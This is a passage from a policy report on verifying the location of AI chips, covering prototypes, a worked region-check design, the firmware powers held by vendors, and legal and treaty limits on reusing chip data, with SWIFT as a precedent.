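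| Yes-or-no answer | Hardware if a fixed circuit produces it; otherwise the vendor's promise | Investigators learn little from a failed check |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Absolute, for what the proof itself reveals | Extra computation, and quantum equipment for the strongest version |
| Location-only responder | Hardware | A new chip design and a wait of several years |
| Owner-started checks | Consent | Smugglers can stay silent |
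| Separate keys | Consent, if different organisations hold them | More keys and certificates to manage |
| Powers that expire | Consent, if renewal needs a second party | Possible gaps in enforcement |
| Public firmware log | Disclosure | Independent observers have to watch it |
| Open design and reproducible builds | Disclosure | Competitors and attackers can study the code |
| Updates the owner can refuse | Consent | Slower security fixes |

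### Prototypes and tests

Researchers have mostly tested whether they can identify and locate a GPU at all, not whether a design can hold a feature to a narrow purpose. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, an early demonstration on H100s used ordinary Google Cloud Run servers as landmarks. A landmark network may therefore not need its own equipment.

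*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a test in which 169 public measurement devices around the world timed connections to a rented Nvidia B200. One device recorded an impossibly fast reply, probably because its registered location was wrong. The other 168 placed the GPU within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 decoy locations. A similar test placed an older V100 within 270 km of its claimed site.

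Results were much worse without a nearby landmark. For a machine in Sofia, the smallest circle had a radius of 3,168 km. The test ruled out nine false locations but wrongly accepted Reykjavik. The candidate sites were also far apart, so the test provides little evidence of whether the method could determine which side of a border a chip was on. According to the study, the method works only for hosts that cooperate.

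The B200 result also shows how an absolute limit can fail. The method needs no vendor key or special access, so a tenant could use it to locate a data centre even if the chip's own location feature revealed nothing.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) tried to identify chips without relying on a secret key that an owner might extract. Their program makes different parts of a GPU race to update a shared counter, and slight manufacturing differences affect the order in which they finish. Across 480 runs on 24 H200s, the program identified the right chip 98.8% of the time from a single run, and 100% of the time when it took the better match from two runs.

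Each run took about 2.9 seconds, which is a problem for a check based on timing. An owner who made the program 1% faster would save 29 ms, enough to move the chip about 2,900 km farther away without changing the total time. Tee and Happel also say researchers still need to test more chips, at different temperatures and after transport.

False alarms are another problem, and they might be frequent, according to a feasibility exercise in *AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

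More independent tests may follow. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a testbed at a government-funded research institute. The institute will plan the attacks without showing Lucid the plan in advance. Before testing starts, the two will agree on rules for publishing the results.

### A region check from start to finish

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company wants to prove that none of its 8,000 chips is in a country on an American list, without revealing the chips' address or what they compute. A slow reply could come from anywhere, so the company has to show that each chip replies to a landmark server too quickly to be in a listed country.

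If the nearest listed country is 500 km from the landmark, a round trip of 3 ms is short enough. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, it puts the chip within 450 km. The check could work like this:

1. Each chip has a location-only responder with its own key and clock. Once a month, the cloud company starts the check.
2. The responder sends a random number to the landmark and starts timing.
3. The landmark signs the number and returns it with a certificate that states its safe limit, here 3 ms.
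4. The responder checks the signatures and the time. If the reply arrived within the limit, it signs a statement containing its serial number, the month and the word "confirmed". Otherwise it signs nothing.
5. The company gives the statements to an auditor, who asks about any chips that are missing.

The auditor learns neither the reply time nor which landmark sent the reply. The landmark still receives the network address the request came from. The company could hide the building's location by routing requests through a gateway 50 km away, which would add up to about a millisecond to the round trip.

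Suppose Washington wants to use the check for sanctions against the company. Officials could add Malaysia to the list and withdraw the certificates of the landmarks there, and all 8,000 chips would then fail the check. No limit in the chip prevents this, because the list is not stored there. The chips would still keep running, because the hardware gives the responder no way to stop them. If the list is public, everyone can see the change.

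To stop them, Nvidia could release GPU firmware that ran only if the owner had loaded a recent "confirmed" statement. The responder's missing connections would not prevent this, because the rest of the GPU would enforce the requirement. A public log would alert customers to the new firmware, and the company could protect itself by refusing the update. But it would then miss Nvidia's later security fixes, and Nvidia could still build the requirement into its next chips.

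The check is harder to use for surveillance in some ways, because the responder cannot reveal the workload. Officials who wanted to monitor chip use would do better to ask Nvidia for the power and utilisation data from Fleet Intelligence, which the responder's design does not limit.

However, the responder could reveal the chip's location. A landmark's operator could issue a certificate with a limit of only 0.1 ms. Any chip that replied "confirmed" would have to be within 15 km of that landmark, and the operator could repeat the test in one town after another until it found the data centre.

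A fixed circuit could prevent this by rejecting any limit below 2 ms, so that no single statement could narrow a chip's location to less than 300 km from a landmark. The operator could still compare overlapping circles around different landmarks, but the company starts the checks and could avoid this by always using the same landmark. However, the check would not work near some borders. For example, a landmark in Gdańsk could never confirm that a chip was outside Russia, because Kaliningrad is less than 300 km away.

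If the United States and China agreed to limit AI training and wanted to reuse the check, small changes to the list could let it show that declared chips had not gone to a country outside the treaty. But like any location check, it could not measure training, and the 300 km minimum would make it worse at detecting chips moved to a secret site nearby. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) points out that computing power has many more legitimate uses than fissile material, so a chip's location is weaker evidence of what its owner is doing.

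The two governments would therefore need other equipment. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes recording data as it passes through the network, then checking random samples on isolated computers. The design doesn't require a chip that both sides trust, so the responder could remain unchanged.

### The power of whoever signs the firmware

The region check is narrow mainly because its circuit is fixed, but most near-term proposals would use firmware instead. A compute security specialist told AI Frontiers that adding location checks this way would not take Nvidia much work, because the chips already have the hardware to communicate. Nvidia could then change the checks just as easily. For example, an update could make firmware that gave a yes or no report exact reply times instead. In the draft by Krishnan and colleagues, one setting determines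 whether a server sends a zero-knowledge proof or its raw latitude and longitude.

The most serious objection to relying on data minimisation is that leaving information out of a report protects the owner only until the vendor signs a version that includes it.

Supporters of chip governance features have already suggested some new uses for them. O'Gara and colleagues say location checks could be used to deactivate chips in countries under export controls. They also suggest that chipmakers could use hardware mechanisms to enforce their own terms, for example against customers who connect gaming GPUs for AI training. IAPS compares disabling chips outside approved regions to the regional locks on printer cartridges. It adds that general location data could help regulators find large clusters and estimate the size of the models being trained on them.

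A narrow location check adds little to the power Nvidia already has. Nvidia signs the firmware for its GPUs, so it could write a kill switch for a chip with no location feature, and a buyer who rejected the check would still face that risk. The check would make misuse somewhat easier by providing a network of landmarks and a routine reason for chips to contact them. But a buyer worried about being switched off would gain more from a public firmware log and the right to refuse updates than from a check limited to a yes-or-no answer.

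### What narrow designs cost a later treaty

Like the designers of programmable platforms, O'Gara and colleagues want tools that leave governments several options. A narrow design deliberately removes some of them. The 2 ms minimum, for example, prevents both officials and treaty inspectors from locating a data centre.

Designers could let the responder accept a shorter limit if the owner's government and several others signed the change. A treaty could then use the responder, but the limit would depend on the governments' consent rather than on the hardware, and a buyer would have to trust those governments not to give in to pressure. Putting the treaty's equipment in the network instead would avoid this problem. The buyer could see the equipment being installed and insist on its removal if the treaty ended.

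Owners will probably replace most of today's chips within about eight years, so a limit fixed in that hardware would not obstruct a treaty for long. But buyers would have to negotiate the same protection again for each new generation of chips.

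## Legal and treaty limits on reusing data and powers

A law or treaty can forbid new uses of a chip's governance features even when the design allows them. It can limit data, meaning who may see a chip's location or usage records and what they may do with them, or powers, meaning whether anyone may stop the chip. Most existing rules concern data, so they would do little for a buyer if someone refused to renew its operating licence. But misuse of data is harder to undo, because a vendor can switch a chip back on, while a data centre's location can't be made secret again once an official knows it.

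### Confidentiality in American export law

Section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act (*§ 4820. Enforcement* in the U.S. Code) generally stops the Commerce Department from publishing what it learns through export control, including licence applications, mandatory company reports and evidence from investigations. Huizenga's June amendment would extend this restriction to chip records, so a competitor could not use a freedom-of-information request to find out where Nvidia's customers keep their chips. The Secretary of Commerce can still release information if that is in the national interest.

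The rule keeps records from the public, but they can travel quite far inside the government:

| Who wants a chip record | How they could get it |
|---|---|
| Agencies that enforce export controls | Officials must pass on relevant information |
| The Treasury's sanctions office | Probably case by case |
| Intelligence agencies | Case by case, or through a centre that coordinates export enforcement |
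| Tax officials | Case by case |
| Congress | The chair or senior minority member of a relevant committee can demand it |

The statute sets no test for case-by-case sharing and does not limit what the receiving agency does with the record. If the Treasury were considering sanctions against a Malaysian cloud company, Commerce could lawfully tell it where the company's chips were. Sharing with intelligence agencies is formally narrower, because the order that set up the coordination centre describes it as passing information about potential export violations between law enforcement and the intelligence agencies (govinfo).

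The Act makes exceptions for census and tax information, but neither exception protects chip records from tax officials. The tax exception limits export officials' access to tax returns to what tax law allows. The census exception leaves the declarations that exporters file for each shipment under a separate rule, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Confidentiality of Electronic Export Information*. That rule lets several agencies use the declarations for export control, although the Census Bureau collects them for statistics.

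A president can also push agencies to share more data. In March 2025 the White House's *Executive Order 14243* (2025) called for removing "unnecessary barriers" to government data. The accompanying fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Eliminates Information Silos* (2025), describes giving officials "full and prompt access" to unclassified records to find waste, fraud and abuse. The order does not concern smuggled chips and cannot override a statute. But where a statute leaves sharing to officials' discretion, as section 1761(h) does, such an order could easily lead them to share.

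### European data rules

Unlike American export law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has a principle of purpose limitation. An organisation must collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and may not later use it in a way incompatible with those purposes. Before reusing data, it must consider how closely the new purpose relates to the old one, what the people concerned would expect, and how the change might affect them.

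However, the regulation protects only information about identifiable people. The serial numbers, location and power use of 8,000 GPUs are normally information about a company. The name of the technician who signed the inventory and the account of an individual customer are personal data, but a vendor could usually remove these and pass on the rest. The regulation also lets governments restrict many of its protections for national security and law enforcement.

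The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, covers some of this gap. Cloud providers must take steps to prevent foreign governments from getting non-personal data held in the EU if handing it over would break European or national law. If no treaty covers a foreign demand, the provider may comply only if:

- the foreign legal system requires the demand to be specific, with reasons and a proportionate scope;
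- a foreign court can review the provider's objection;
- that court can take account of the legal interests that EU law protects.

The provider must then hand over as little data as the demand allows, and must usually tell the customer first.

This would help a German cloud company if Commerce demanded usage records the company held in a European data centre. It would help less if the company had agreed to send the data to Nvidia in the United States, because the data would no longer be held in the EU. A customer can also report to Commerce voluntarily, though it may have little choice if refusing means losing access to new chips. European regulators could fine the provider but could not punish the American government for demanding the data.

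The June amendment would address some of these conflicts by requiring Commerce to propose how its regulations could work in countries with privacy or data-localisation laws, and to allow flexible approaches where those laws require them. For example, Commerce might accept an audit by a European company without requiring the underlying records to be moved to the United States.

The EU also has a blocking statute, which forbids European companies to comply with certain American sanctions, mainly on Cuba and Iran. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland ended its phone and internet contracts with an Iranian bank's Hamburg branch after the United States restored sanctions on Iran. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the statute could make such a termination void, unless keeping the contract would harm the company disproportionately. A vendor that stopped renewing a customer's operating licences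 would be in a similar position, but only if the EU had added the relevant American law to the statute's list.

### What a Chinese operator could not report

China's Data Security Law of 2021 is much stricter about foreign officials. It bars anyone in China from giving data stored there, whether personal or company data, to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. If export enforcement agents from the US Commerce Department asked the owner of 1,000 Nvidia chips in Shenzhen for its inventory, location records or tenants' names, the owner could not lawfully provide them without that approval.

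It is less clear whether the owner could let its chips reply to Nvidia's servers. Nvidia is not a law enforcement body, but Chinese regulators could treat it as a channel to one if they knew it shared results with Commerce. Data that China classes as "important" also needs a government security assessment before it leaves the country. The fine for giving data to foreign law enforcement can reach 5 million yuan (about $700,000) in serious cases. This fine is small compared with the price of 1,000 chips, but the authorities can also close the business.

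The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, also from 2021, forbids organisations to carry out or help with foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese citizens or companies, and those harmed can sue. An operator might therefore also break this law if it identified a sanctioned Chinese tenant so that the US government could cut off the tenant's access, or if it closed the tenant's account to keep its own licences. The operator could end up unable to comply with both countries' laws.

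China's data laws are less of an obstacle to a treaty than to US export controls. The Data Security Law tells the authorities to handle foreign requests for data according to treaties that China has joined, or on the basis of equality and reciprocity. Beijing could approve the same location reports for an international inspector that it had forbidden a company to send to the US Commerce Department.

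### Confidentiality in nuclear and chemical inspections

The IAEA's model safeguards agreement for members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, INFCIRC/153, requires the agency to take "every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets". The agency may not give information from inspections to other governments, and only staff who need it for safeguards may see it. If a government considers a reactor's design especially sensitive, inspectors can study the documents on the government's premises without taking copies. The main exception concerns suspected violations. If the agency's board finds that the agency cannot verify that nuclear material has stayed in peaceful use, the board can report this to all members and to the UN Security Council.

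A treaty on AI chips could adopt most of this directly. Inspectors would keep the addresses of declared data centres confidential, and other governments would learn only whether the inspectors could account for the chips.

The Chemical Weapons Convention allows more sharing, and its members routinely receive some of each other's declarations. Its Confidentiality Annex limits the inspecting organisation to requiring "only the minimum amount of information and data necessary". Staff sign secrecy agreements that last for five years after they leave. Under the convention itself, a government may use confidential information from the organisation "exclusively in connection with its rights and obligations under this Convention". A chip treaty would need a similar rule to keep its data out of sanctions and export cases.

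But domestic law can weaken such a promise. The U.S. Code's *Confidentiality of information*, part of the American statute that implements the convention, exempts companies' confidential information from freedom-of-information requests. It also directs officials to give that information to other federal agencies enforcing the statute "or any other law". Those agencies can therefore use what American companies report directly to the U.S. government, even though the convention limits what the government may do with confidential information from the inspecting organisation.

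Neither treaty provides a court where a company could sue over a leak. The chemical weapons organisation can discipline staff and lift their immunity so that a national court can try them, but the annex exempts the organisation itself from liability. Confidentiality rules do not protect information that a government collects secretly outside the agreed channel, as American agents reportedly did with hidden antennas in Iraq.

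### How Europe limited American use of payment data

SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative owned by its member banks, carries the messages that banks send each other about international payments. It stored every message on two servers, one in Europe and one in the United States. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began ordering SWIFT to hand over messages from the American server to help find terrorists' money. Banks had sent the messages to make payments, and neither they nor their customers knew about this second use.

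The New York Times and other newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. That September, Belgium's privacy commission concluded that SWIFT had broken European data protection rules, though it cleared the company two years later. In 2007 the Treasury promised in writing to use the data only against terrorism, and it later let a French judge check its compliance. At that point, the limits still depended entirely on American promises.

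Europe gained leverage when SWIFT moved its data. From January 2010, SWIFT stored European messages only in Europe, so the US Treasury could no longer get them with a US order. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement on access to the data that February. In July it accepted a revised agreement, which took effect on 1 August.

The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) describes how the system works:

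1. About once a month, the Treasury draws up a request for certain types of message from certain regions. The director of its sanctions office gives final approval.
2. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks that the request is as narrow as possible. This takes about two days.
3. SWIFT sends the messages in bulk.
4. A Treasury analyst who wants to search them must first record the suspect's link to terrorism.
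5. Overseers check every search, many of them as they happen, and can block it. SWIFT appointed three full-time overseers, and the Commission appointed another.
6. The Treasury deletes messages that no search has extracted within five years.

Between December 2018 and November 2021, analysts made 29,807 searches. The overseers questioned 697 and blocked 114, or about one in 260, because the search terms were too broad. The review team examined 20 searches itself and found no violations. If 1% of all searches had violations, a sample of 20 would miss them about 82% of the time, so the overseers' checks are much better evidence.

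The European Commission's *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) concludes that, overall, both sides were applying the safeguards properly. The European Parliament's summary of the previous review reports the same conclusion for 2016 to 2018. But the Commission asked the Treasury to explain better why each request was as narrow as possible, and to write down its procedures for deciding how long to keep extracted data.

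Other evidence is less favourable. In 2011 the body that supervised data protection at Europol reported that the Treasury's first written requests had been too vague to check properly. The Treasury had given some missing details orally and forbidden Europol's staff to take notes. By the 2022 review the supporting documents had improved enough that Europol did not need to ask for more. But the total volume of data remains secret, and the Treasury could read the review before publication to identify classified or sensitive information.

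Europe also has an interest in keeping the programme. Its authorities made 508 search requests during the three years, and almost half of all leads went to Europol and EU countries. Europol both checks the American requests and uses the results, so the Commission stresses that the two roles must stay separate.

In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden suggested that the US National Security Agency had been collecting SWIFT data by other means. This exposed the agreement's weakest point, which was that its overseers could monitor the Treasury's searches but not what another agency might be doing. The European Parliament voted by 280 to 254 to call for the agreement's suspension, but it had no power to suspend the agreement itself. The Commission consulted Washington, found no evidence of a breach and kept the agreement in force.

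The agreement still shows that outsiders can limit a state's use of data after that state has begun using it secretly. Europe could do this because it controlled access to data that the US government wanted. Buyers of AI chips might gain similar leverage by storing location records outside the United States and releasing them only through an overseer appointed by their own government. Buyers whose records already go to Nvidia's servers have much less leverage.

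### Who could enforce a limit on chip data and powers

A law or treaty on chip features could include several safeguards, but the United States would write most of the rules that bind it. Each safeguard therefore needs someone who could enforce it against Washington:

| Safeguard | Who could enforce it against Washington | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Closed list of uses | American courts, if buyers can sue | Congress adds a use |
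| Separate agencies | Congress and internal watchdogs | The president orders them to share |
| Expiry date | Nobody needs to, because the power ends by itself | Congress keeps renewing it |
| Independent audit | An auditor who can block access | The government uses another channel |
| Remedy for wrongly disabled buyers | Courts or arbitrators | Nobody can collect the money |
| Bar on using treaty data for export control | The other parties | Nobody can prove the misuse |

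A closed list of permitted purposes, such as detecting illegal diversion, would forbid officials from using chip records for anything else. American tax law already works like this. It lists who may receive tax information, makes unauthorised disclosure a crime and lets taxpayers sue for damages.

Even so, officials can stretch an exception. In 2025 the Internal Revenue Service agreed to give immigration officers the addresses of people they were looking for, relying on an exception for criminal investigations. Judges disagreed about whether this was lawful, and one blocked it that November. Her ruling relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, whose provisions on judicial review do not apply to most export-control decisions. Congress would therefore need to pair a closed list for chip records with a right to sue, and extend that right to foreign buyers.

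Congress can also repeal a limit when people need it most. In 1942 it lifted the confidentiality of census records for the war effort, and in 1943 the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names of Japanese Americans living in the Washington area. A treaty would discourage repeal, because other countries could respond by leaving it.

A separate agency could hold the full chip records and tell Commerce only which chips had failed a check, which would keep the records away from officials who impose sanctions. Because both agencies would answer to the same president, a statute would need to require the separation. The SWIFT programme has no such separation, since the Treasury's sanctions office approves the requests. It relies on a rule limiting searches to terrorism and on overseers, who would have to block a search aimed at an ordinary Russian oil company.

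An expiry date on a power is the easiest safeguard to enforce, because the power lapses unless the government acts to keep it. In March 2020, for example, Congress let a contested surveillance power over business records lapse, though it has repeatedly renewed another that covers foreigners' communications. An expiry date for data is weaker because outsiders can't confirm that every copy has been deleted, which is also true of a secret key.

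An audit does the most good before officials use the data. The SWIFT overseers can block a search, while an annual report could only describe it afterwards. It also matters who appoints the auditor. The Commission's 2022 conclusions cite a favourable opinion from the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. In January 2025 the Trump administration removed the board's Democratic members, leaving too few members for it to work normally. A US president could not dismiss overseers appointed by the EU or Malaysia, but could deny them access.

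Buyers whose chips a vendor has wrongly disabled need a quick remedy, because chips soon become obsolete and a court victory two years later would be worth little. The chips could keep running until an independent panel decides the case. Alternatively, the vendor could deposit money in a bank outside the United States for arbitrators to use to compensate the buyer. The vendor would have to make this deposit when it sold the chips, because paying the money in once the buyer was on the Treasury's list of blocked persons might require the Treasury's permission.

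Barring the use of treaty data for export control would encourage countries to declare their chips honestly, especially smuggled ones. But some treaty designs deliberately connect treaty monitoring with export control. The notes to a draft AI treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It propose allowing chip sales to members, whose chips inspectors would monitor, but not to other countries. They also suggest that members could stop non-members from renting members' chips. One compromise would let exporters act on the international body's published finding that a country had broken the treaty, but not on the inspection records behind it.

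The ban on reusing data would also have to cover American domestic regulators. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* points out that many treaty verification methods would work for domestic regulation too. American developers might resist inspections if their regulator could use everything the inspectors found.

Proving a violation would be difficult. An American investigator who learned from treaty data that a warehouse in Shenzhen held smuggled chips could look for the same facts in shipping records and present only those records in court. The international body could make such misuse harder by withholding individual records from governments, as the IAEA does. If China still suspected misuse, it could stop sending data or leave the treaty without proving its case to an American judge. But China would then also lose its ability to monitor American data centres,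 so it would probably tolerate some misuse first.
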